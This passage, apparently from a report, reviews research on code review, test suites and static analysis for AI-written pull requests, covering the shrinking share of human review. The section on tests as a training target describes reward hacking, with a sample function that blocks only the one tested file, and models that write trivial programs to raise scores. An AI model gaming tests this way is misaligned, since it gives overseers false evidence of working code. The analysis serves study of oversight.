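Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's laptops, requires review of every change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 of the project's reviews in which someone identified a security defect with 374 in which one went unnoticed.

The comparison can show how the two kinds of review differed, but 516 of 890, or 58%, is not the share of defects that reviewers caught. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, and the second contains only vulnerabilities that somebody discovered later.

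Reviews were more likely to find the defect if they took longer, if the two developers had often reviewed each other's work, or if the change was a bug fix. They were less likely to find it if the change touched many directories, if programmers had already changed the file many times, or if the developer had done many reviews overall. The last result fits the experiments on planted vulnerabilities, in which years of experience predicted little.

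The kinds of defect also differed between the two groups, so reviewers probably find some kinds more easily than others, as they did in the vacation experiment. The effect of review time is unclear here too, because finding a vulnerability can lengthen a review.

### Agents' pull requests

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public collection of changes that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to GitHub projects. Researchers usually study the 33,596 pull requests that went to projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. The agents had submitted these by the start of August 2025, so the results describe older models.

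*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests. They merged documentation and changes to build and test automation most often, and bug fixes and performance improvements least often. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports a higher merge rate for agents, 76.8%, because it leaves out pull requests that were still open. The rate for people's pull requests was 82.8%.

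Several teams have measured how often projects merge an agent's change as it stands, but each defines this differently.

| Source | Merged agent pull requests | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology | 1,664 | no revisions during review | 75% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 364 | no visible exchange with the agent and no edits by a reviewer | 79% |
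| Watanabe and colleagues | about 475, all by Claude Code | a single commit (one saved set of edits) | 55% |

The 75% figure covers 197 open-source projects and comes from a conference paper that Lewis summarises in the blog post *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*. Lewis takes it as a sign that pull requests "sail through" review. But Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, also looked at people's pull requests and found that projects merged 58.5% of those with a single commit, slightly more than the agent's 54.9%. So projects commonly merge changes unrevised, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

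*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual reading of 364 merged pull requests. A person had visibly steered the agent or edited the code in 29 of Copilot's 49, but in only 1 of Codex's 167. This difference probably has more to do with the tools than with the reviewers. Copilot's agent works inside the pull request, where each instruction is recorded. Codex users could read the change and ask for revisions in Codex's own window before they opened a pull request, and GitHub has no record of that.

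### How many changes nobody reviewed

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests. Other agents were the only reviewers of 22.6%, and people helped review the remaining 15.9%. Some of their comments were instructions to the agent rather than judgements of its code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports much less alarming figures. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's were merged without human review. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies combine their data. Suppose one project receives 900 agent pull requests and reviews none of them, while nine other projects receive 10 each and review them all. Then 91% of the 990 pull requests had no review, but the average unreviewed share across the ten projects is 10%. The first figure is better for judging how much unreviewed code exists,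 and the second for judging what a typical project does.

Projects also seem to choose which agent changes to review. Among those that merged some without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of restructuring changes and 25% of bug fixes. This order seems to match the risk, though a faulty test can hide a bug in the code it is supposed to check. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, and a smaller share of projects merged every agent change without review. Projects may have become more careful, or their reviewers may have fallen behind.

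Large AI projects are a special case because their contributors use AI heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI. The rate for AI-written ones was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for accounts that organisations use to run fleets of agents. Review comments per line of code also fell as the amount of code grew. Bodkin and colleagues use these results to argue for audits in which developers must explain their work to an independent examiner.

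Review also varies with who submits the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among pull requests people had made with AI, those from contributors who did not own the code they changed got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite, since a newcomer is less likely to know what a change could break.

None of these records shows how carefully anyone read the code. If a project merges a change with no comments, a reviewer may have studied it for an hour and found nothing wrong, or approved it after a glance. The person who asked the agent for the code may also have checked it before submitting it. The median pull request written by a person has no comments on particular lines, according to a study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites, and neither does the median one written by an agent.

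### Agents' changes that concern security

Reviewers may take more care when a pull request is about security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) searched the AIDev collection for security terms, had a language model check the matches, and kept 675 pull requests. Projects had merged 52.4% of them, compared with 71.5% of all agent pull requests.

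The researchers then ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the pull requests (15.4%), it raised at least one alert that it had not raised before. The paper lists the results by agent, and adding them up shows how they relate to the projects' decisions:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
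| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Among the pull requests that projects had decided on, they merged 64% of those with new alerts and 61% of those without. Either reviewers didn't notice most of the flaws, or most of the alerts were harmless and reviewers were right to ignore them. Rabbi and colleagues did not check by hand whether an attacker could exploit the flagged code, so their study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

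Counting alerts instead of pull requests makes it look as though projects reject flawed code, because a few rejected pull requests had many of the alerts. One had 109 of Semgrep's 853 alerts, and rejected pull requests from Copilot had 289 of the 306 alerts about regular expressions that can take extremely long to run. But merged pull requests had at least 57 of the 87 alerts for path traversal, the kind of hole in the `/safedir` function.

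The track records of the project and the submitter predicted acceptance better than anything about the code. Projects that merged most pull requests also merged most of the model-written ones. Submitters whose earlier pull requests had all been accepted had about ten times the odds of acceptance of those who had none accepted. Pull requests that included tests had about half the odds of those that didn't, perhaps because the tests were poor or because agents wrote tests for the riskier changes. Pull requests were often rejected for inactivity or missing tests rather than for a vulnerability.

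*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, about 4% of the total, after checking matches by hand. The agents seldom repaired a specific vulnerability and more often added tests, documentation or better error handling, or changed a configuration. Projects merged a smaller share of these pull requests than of others and took longer to decide on them. Rejection was more closely associated with a pull request's length and complexity than with whether it mentioned a security topic.

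Siddiq and colleagues see the lower merge rate and the longer wait as signs of closer scrutiny. Neglect could also explain both, since a pull request that nobody wants to deal with waits a long time and may never be merged. In the records Rabbi and colleagues studied, closer scrutiny did not keep out the code that Semgrep flagged.

### A company that set out to double its output

Public records mix thousands of projects with different habits, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized software company through a rapid increase in AI use. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company shared data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part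 in the analysis.

Monthly pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI. Not all of the increase was due to AI, since developers chose when to start using it and how much. The main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

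| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers evidently handled the additional work by approving it without discussion.

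The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also roughly tripled, the number of these pull requests grew about ninefold. AI tools are recorded as having reviewed most of them, but that doesn't show how well the tools find flaws.

Reviewers do not seem to have been easier on AI-labelled code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target was set, pull requests with the AI label were as likely as those without it to get a human review. They also got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to decision, perhaps because reviewers looked harder or because the pull requests waited longer in a queue. The decline in human review is therefore more likely to come from the number of changes than from trust in AI.

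*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites another sign of extra effort on AI-written code. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company.

### What merges and reverts leave out

If reviewers at the company were approving more flawed code, one might expect more of it to be undone or fixed later. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways and found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change.

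A flat revert rate is weak evidence, because it depends on how many flaws people discover as well as on how many there are:

share of changes reverted = share that are flawed × share of flawed changes that someone finds and reverts

If 10% of merged changes are flawed and programmers find and revert a fifth of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 15% are flawed but programmers find and revert only 13% of those, the rate is still about 2%. The second case is plausible at a company where fewer people read the code, since a flaw in unread code is likely to stay hidden until it causes trouble.

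Revert counts also leave out flaws that programmers repair with an ordinary bug fix. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage level of April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones from AI. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the growth may come from how the pull requests were classified. The faster growth in bug fixes is still a reason not to conclude that quality held steady.

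Some researchers instead follow code after a project accepts it. Rahman and Shihab tracked more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects. According to Lewis's summary of their results, programmers were 16% less likely at any given time to modify agents' code than people's. Bug fixes made up 26.3% of the modifications to agents' code, compared with 23% for people's code.

If programmers modify agents' code 0.84 times as often as people's, and 26.3% of those modifications are bug fixes, then agents' code gets about 0.96 times as many bug fixes, which is practically the same rate. Lewis infers that AI code has more hidden bugs, which stay unrepaired for longer. But the similar rates could mean either that agents' code is about as good as people's or that programmers are slower to find bugs in code that nobody on the project wrote.

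*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for managing software teams. As their teams went from low to high AI use, pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Osmani points out that Faros AI sells into this market. The rise in unreviewed changes agrees with what He and colleagues saw, but the company's figures are less reliable because outsiders can't easily check how it calculated them.

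The company that He and colleagues studied had many new code repositories, a public target and no limits on spending for AI tools. They regard its gain in output as an upper bound for the industry, but human review could decline more than it did there at a company with fewer reviewers or weaker automatic checks.

### What developers say about their reviews

Surveys can cover what project records leave out, such as whether a reviewer thought about security before approving a change. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and then surveyed 182 people, most of whom reviewed code several times a week. The survey began with general questions about review, and questions about security came later.

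When asked what kinds of issue they looked for, 9 of the 182 respondents (5%) mentioned security. When later asked about security directly, 111 (61%) said that they always considered it. The first question was partly about problems they had recently reported, so some may have considered security but found nothing to report. But the direct question may have led people to overstate their attention to security, because few want to admit that they ignore it. The experiments suggest that the first answers are closer to the truth, because reviewers found far more vulnerabilities when told to look for security issues.

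Respondents neglected security for several reasons. Of the 182, 126 worked for organisations that expected developers to ensure it, but about two-thirds said their companies provided no security training. The difficulty they named most often was a lack of training and knowledge (44 people). Eight mentioned outside libraries, whose code a reviewer often can't see. Others said some flaws appear only when the program runs, or only when a reviewer considers how distant parts of the code work together. Developers also skipped security because of assumptions about their application, such as who could reach it.

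In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners on how they judged pull requests from people and from AI. For AI-written ones, respondents gave more weight to reasoning through the change independently than to tests or explanations. They were more likely to withhold approval if unsure, and they wanted to know where the code came from and who took responsibility for it. However, they described much the same checks and technical reasons for stopping a review for both kinds of code.

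These answers are hard to reconcile with the records. Reviewers who withhold approval when in doubt should leave questions or requests, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, only about a fifth of pull requests had a written comment from a human reviewer at the end. The respondents may be more careful than most, or may have described how they think people ought to review. They may also not write down their reasoning. Their answers could also be accurate for the reviews they do but leave out the growing number of changes that nobody reviews.

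Some developers say they read little or none of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The programmer who scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked gave a similar account. A few remarks can't show how common this is, but developers have more reason to exaggerate how much code they read than how little.

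Asking for a named owner, as the survey respondents wanted, might make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's work more thoroughly. This is still untested for code review, and someone who approves forty changes a day could sign all of them without reading any more than before.

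## How far passing tests can replace a reviewer

Many projects run automatic tests on every change, including changes that nobody reads. Wen and colleagues and Mehta also relied on tests in their research, counting a model's code as correct if it passed. If passing were good evidence that code is sound, a project with more changes than its reviewers can read could use tests alone to decide which to accept.

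A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. The three tests below use pytest, a common Python testing tool, to check the `/safedir` function, `open_safe_file`. They require `/safedir/report.txt` to contain the word "hello".

```python
import pytest

def test_opens_file_inside():
    assert open_safe_file("/safedir/report.txt").read() == "hello"

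def test_refuses_file_outside():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe_file("/etc/passwd")

def test_refuses_path_that_climbs_out():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe_file("/safedir/../etc/passwd")
```

The `assert` line checks the content of the file. The two `pytest.raises` blocks pass only if the function stops with a `PermissionError`. The function passes all three tests, which between them run every line of it. It fails this one:

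```python
def test_refuses_similar_directory():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe_file("/safedir_other/file")
```

A test for the symbolic-link hole would also fail, but only if the programmer thought to create a link on the disk before running it.

### Why a passing suite can leave a hole open

Tests cover only a few inputs. There are more than 10³⁶ possible paths of 20 characters, so a programmer picks one inside the directory, one outside it and one containing `..` to represent whole groups. The paths that expose the flaw belong to a group the programmer didn't test. Random paths wouldn't help, because almost none begin with `/safedir`.

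Someone also has to know the right answer for each input. A programmer who thinks a link in `/safedir` counts as a file in `/safedir` might write a test that expects the link to open. That test would pass with the security flaw in place and fail if someone fixed it. A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If the programmer had tested with `/etc/shadow`, a file that ordinary Linux users can't read, the operating system would have raised the `PermissionError` even if the function had no check.

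Tests usually cover only what the request specifies. This request doesn't specify whether every visitor may read every file in `/safedir`, so a programmer who works from it won't test whether one customer can download another's invoice.

Most security requirements are prohibitions, which are the hardest requirements to test. For example, a function may be required to open files in `/safedir` and never outside it. One successful run is fair evidence that it meets the first requirement, but the second covers every possible path. One failed test shows that the function violates the second requirement, but no number of passed tests can prove that it complies. Attackers also look for the inputs that the programmer didn't test.

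### Wrong code that passes

In 2023 researchers often judged models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with about ten tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 tests per problem. They had ChatGPT write awkward inputs and varied these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting part of a text. They used the output of HumanEval's reference solutions as the correct answers.

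One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer had a mistake that this simplified version reproduces:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the function finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line turns the result back into a set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. Python happens to list the numbers 0 to 7 in ascending order anyway, so the mistake shows only with larger numbers.

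| Input lists | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
| `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The original benchmark had tests like those in the first two rows, and Liu and colleagues added tests like the one in the last row. With the extra tests, the largest drop in score among 26 models was 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model got, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. Some of the reference solutions were also wrong.

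This method might well expose the similar-directory hole in the `/safedir` function. Deleting a slash from `/safedir/report.txt` gives `/safedirreport.txt`. A correct function refuses that path, while the flawed one tries to open it and reports that the file doesn't exist. But the method needs a correct version for comparison, and a team that has just asked a model for the function doesn't have one. The method also can't put a link on the disk, because it only edits the path.

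Larger tasks have the same problem. Mehta's 50 bug reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed the problem. The benchmark then runs tests from the project, which the model hasn't seen, on the model's patch.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original programmer had changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a model write tests, and for 29.6% of the patches they found one that gave different results on the tool's patch and the programmer's fix. A difference isn't always an error, because two programmers may reasonably treat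 an unusual case differently, so they judged 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejected ordinary points when a certain setting was off, reporting that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The programmer who fixed this corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library accepted ordinary points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. The patch passed the benchmark's tests.

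Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher share of wrong patches. They wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 problems and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

These scores allow a rough estimate of the original tests' recall. The leading agent's patches failed the original tests on 21.2% of problems and failed only the stronger tests on another 16.6%. If the stronger tests were always right, the original tests caught 21.2 of every 37.8 wrong patches, a recall of 0.56. Agents can usually run a project's existing tests before submitting a patch, so they had probably already fixed the bugs that are easiest to catch.

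The stronger tests may not always be right, though. In one problem, the agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The new call accepts only text, so the original programmer converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. The stronger test uses a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some programmers would call that test unfair. To avoid overly strict tests, the researchers collected alternative patches that three models voted correct, and loosened any test that rejected one. This step would miss mistakes that the models had in common.

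### Patches that pass and maintainers' decisions

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, look for more than passing tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, and were not told which patches came from people and which from models.

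The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even with this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

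Many of the rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, and GPT-5's patches did noticeably worse on code quality than those of Anthropic's models. But the maintainers also rejected some passing patches for breaking other code or not solving the problem, so the tests missed some functional failures. Nobody ran further tests to check those verdicts.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because they had a single attempt, while a person would normally respond to the reviewer's comments and try again. The review was also unusual because the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR measured what the maintainers rejected but didn't measure what they missed, so the accepted patches may contain bugs that both the tests and the maintainers overlooked.

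### Code that works and is insecure

Tests of ordinary behaviour give the least protection against vulnerabilities. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, reports that attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs in BaxBench, a benchmark of programs that run behind websites. Kadam also ran thirteen current models on several benchmarks. In SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

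The BaxBench figure is a share of working programs, and the SusVibes figure is a share of all tasks. If agents produced working code on seven tasks in ten, a figure of four tasks in ten would equal 57% of the working solutions. Both benchmarks concentrate on tasks where security matters, so the share of vulnerable programs in everyday work is probably lower.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied how vulnerable code passes tests. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable attempts. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of the attempts that passed the functional checks. The researchers read these and confirmed a vulnerability in 170.

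In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task called for. One task was to repair code that built an operating-system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but still passed the input to the shell, which runs such commands. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. In another 52 cases the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it wrote a defence that an attacker could get around. One of those defences restricted file paths by comparing text, much as the `/safedir` function does.

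In another case, one agent planned the work as two steps, reading a file and formatting the response, but left out the requirement that the program stay inside a safe directory. A second agent followed the plan when writing the code, and a third approved the code because it did everything the plan listed.

The 170 cases are 17% of the attempts, but this is not the rate at which tests miss vulnerabilities. Bai and colleagues chose some of the tasks to find new kinds of failure, and they read only the code that their automatic checks had flagged, so the count leaves out vulnerabilities that those checks missed. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than the models most programmers use now.

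### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that does what was requested. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, GPT-4's solution to the `/safedir` task refuses a forbidden path with an error named `FileAccessError`. The request doesn't specify which error to use, but a test that requires `PermissionError` would reject this solution.

Such tests were common in SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems.

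| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The original programmer chose that name and it isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs in one change. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

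The 59.4% applies to the problems the model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the share of flawed problems in the benchmark at only 5% to 10%.

METR found fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and judged that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may still correctly reject the patch a model submitted. With only 27 problems, the true rate of wrongful rejections could also be close to one in five.

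OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the estimate may be low.

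Besides overly strict tests, the engineers found tests too weak to show whether the requested feature was complete. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to programmers writing tests to check one particular change rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

When a correct change fails a faulty test, a programmer can read the test and fix it. A faulty test does more damage when a model wrote the code and keeps editing it until the test passes, because the model may turn correct code into wrong code.

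### Tests as a target

AI developers can use test results in place of graders' ratings as the reward in training. Tests cost less than graders, and tidy code doesn't sway them. But this kind of training favours any program that passes, whether or not it does the task. The following function, for instance, passes all three of the original tests for the `/safedir` task:

```python
def open_safe_file(path):
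    if os.path.abspath(path) == "/etc/passwd":
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(path)
```

It blocks the one forbidden file that the tests try to open, but opens every other file. Anyone who read it would reject it at once. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two easy tests made subtler mistakes of this kind. Kadam reports that some models trained on a single measure from among the other automatic measures of code quality have similarly raised their score without improving the code, in some cases by writing trivial programs.

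A milder version occurs without any training when an agent revises its code until the tests pass. Suppose the tests let through one wrong attempt in ten. An agent that tries ten different wrong solutions has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one past the tests. The chance is smaller if the agent keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-5 often did in Mehta's experiment. Teams can limit the problem by keeping some tests that the agent can't see or run.

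The model can write the tests as well, but if it has misread the bug report, its tests will probably contain the same misreading. Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test before it changed any code. The share of patches that fixed the bug stayed about the same, at 44.0% with the instruction and 44.4% without it. The share rose by 4 to 6 points on three of the five projects and fell by 8 to 10 on the other two, where Mehta thinks that writing tests used up effort the model needed for hard problems. The number of tasks on which all five attempts produced a wrong patch fell from 19 to 16, so the instruction may have helped a little with some misunderstandings.

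A model that writes tests by looking at finished code can also copy the code's mistakes into the tests. If it runs the `fill_missing` function on the scores 4, −1 and 6 and records the output, it gets a test that expects 4, 3 and 6. The test passes, but it will fail if somebody corrects the average. Such tests help people notice later changes, but they are no evidence that the code was right to begin with. A person or model that has seen only the request is a better source of tests for new code.

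### Tests that help a person decide

Tests can help a reviewer as well as stand in for one. In test-driven review, the reviewer reads the tests before the code. The three `/safedir` tests take a few seconds to read, and they show which situations the author considered. The reviewer can then look for missing cases, which is easier than working them out from the function itself. However, the tests may narrow the reviewer's attention to the cases they cover.

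A tool can also generate a test and ask the programmer to confirm the expected result. For the function that adds up members' charges, it might ask whether someone with 50 approved and 50 refunded should owe nothing. Nearly anyone who has read the task would say yes, and the test would fail because the function returns 50. This should help most when people never try an input that reveals the defect, which was the most common failure in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. It would do less for participants who saw the evidence and misread it.

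Wang and colleagues used generated tests in this way when they judged patches by hand. To assess the patch for the mathematics library by reading alone, they would have had to look up how two other functions behave. The generated test created a point with an imaginary coordinate while the setting was off, and showed that the programmer's fix rejected it and the tool's patch didn't. But only 22 of the 77 differences they examined clearly involved an error. In the rest, someone still had to decide which behaviour was right, and the original request didn't always make that clear.

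Their method compares a patch with a trusted fix. A programmer without one could ask a model for two solutions, look for an input that gives different results, and decide which result is right. This will miss any mistake both solutions share, which is a serious limitation if the same model wrote both.

### Checking the tests themselves

A common measure of a set of tests is coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. The three `/safedir` tests have 100% coverage, but the function still has two holes. The mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that the tests detect, is more demanding, because a test has to notice a wrong result and not merely run the line. Here are four mutants of `open_safe_file`:

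| Change to the function | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Reverse the `if` condition | all three |
| Delete the line that raises the error | both tests of forbidden paths |
| Use `path` without resolving it first | the test with `..` |
| Shorten `"/safedir"` to `"/safe"` | none |

The score is 3 out of 4. One mutant survives because no test tries a directory whose name resembles the permitted one. A programmer could add a test that the function refuses `/safe_other/file`. This would raise the score to 4 out of 4, but the function would still open `/safedir_other/file`. Killing every mutant shows only that the tests detect those changes to the code, and the original code may still be wrong. Still, a programmer who has just written a test for `/safe_other` is likely to think of `/safedir_other` next, so a reviewer may learn more from the list of surviving mutants than from the score.

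Yu and colleagues found gaps in SWE-bench's tests by having a model write mutants, in this case patches that looked right and passed the tests but contained a mistake. The model then wrote new tests to catch them. Which tests are used matters much more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues cut their average from 764 tests per problem to 16, with little loss of effectiveness, by keeping only tests that ran new parts of the code, caught additional mutants or caught additional wrong programs.

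### Flaws that suit tests and flaws that suit readers

Tests do better than readers on small slips in code that someone has thought to check. Almost nobody in the silent-defect experiment corrected the `<=` that merged back-to-back classes, but a test with two such classes would fail every time. Tests are also better at catching damage elsewhere in a project. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 7.8% of patches failed the rest of a project's tests. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may not know what else depends on them. Tests also run again after every later change, while a reviewer approves one version.

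Reviewers do better than tests when the code works but its author made a bad choice. A program that hashes passwords with MD5 can still store and check them correctly, so it passes ordinary tests, but most of the reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to look for security issues noticed the problem. Reviewers can also see that a function handles only the cases in the tests, or that it duplicates something the project already has.

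Missing checks are hard for both tests and reviewers to catch. Most reviewers of the vacation code did not notice that it accepted a negative number of days. A test with −3 days would have caught the flaw, but a programmer who thinks of that test has already found the flaw. For flaws of this kind, a test is mostly useful after the fix, when it can catch a later change that reintroduces the flaw.

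## Static analysers and security scanners as aids to reviewers

A static analyser searches source code for flaws without running it. Each of its rules describes a kind of flaw and works on any number of programs, whereas a test needs an input that exposes a particular flaw. Many teams run a security scanner, an analyser that looks for vulnerabilities, on every pull request, so that the reviewer sees its warnings next to the changed lines.

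### Patterns and data flow

Here is a function with the SQL injection from the vacation experiment, written as an illustration. It looks up an employee by the ID in a web request:

```python
def find_employee(request, database):
    employee_id = request.args["id"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
    return database.execute(query)
```

The first line of the function reads the ID from the request, the next inserts it into a database command, and the last runs the command.

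Pattern matching compares code with templates of bad code. A simple rule might flag any line that uses `+` to join a variable to text beginning with `SELECT`, including the third line here. It would also flag `"SELECT * FROM " + TABLE_NAME`, which is harmless if the table name is fixed in the program. It would miss the flaw if the programmer had built the command with Python's `format` instead of `+`.

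Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. Its rules list sources, where untrusted data comes in; sinks, which are operations that such data makes dangerous; and sanitisers, which are steps that make the data safe. The analyser warns if data can travel from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser. In this function it follows the ID from `request.args` into `employee_id`, then into `query`, and finally into `database.execute`. It makes no difference how the programmer joined the text. The usual repair is to pass the ID separately:

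```python
    return database.execute("SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = ?", (employee_id,))
```

The database then never reads the ID as part of the command. The rule treats only the first argument of `execute` as a sink, so the warning goes away.

Data-flow analysis makes mistakes too. If the data passes through a library for which the analyser has no rules, the analyser loses track of it and misses the flaw. If a programmer has written a function that removes everything but digits from the ID, and the rules don't list that function as a sanitiser, the analyser raises a false alarm. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, distinguishes those that examine one function at a time from those that follow data between functions. The first kind would miss this flaw if one function read the ID and another ran the command.

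### Flaws that depend on what the application means

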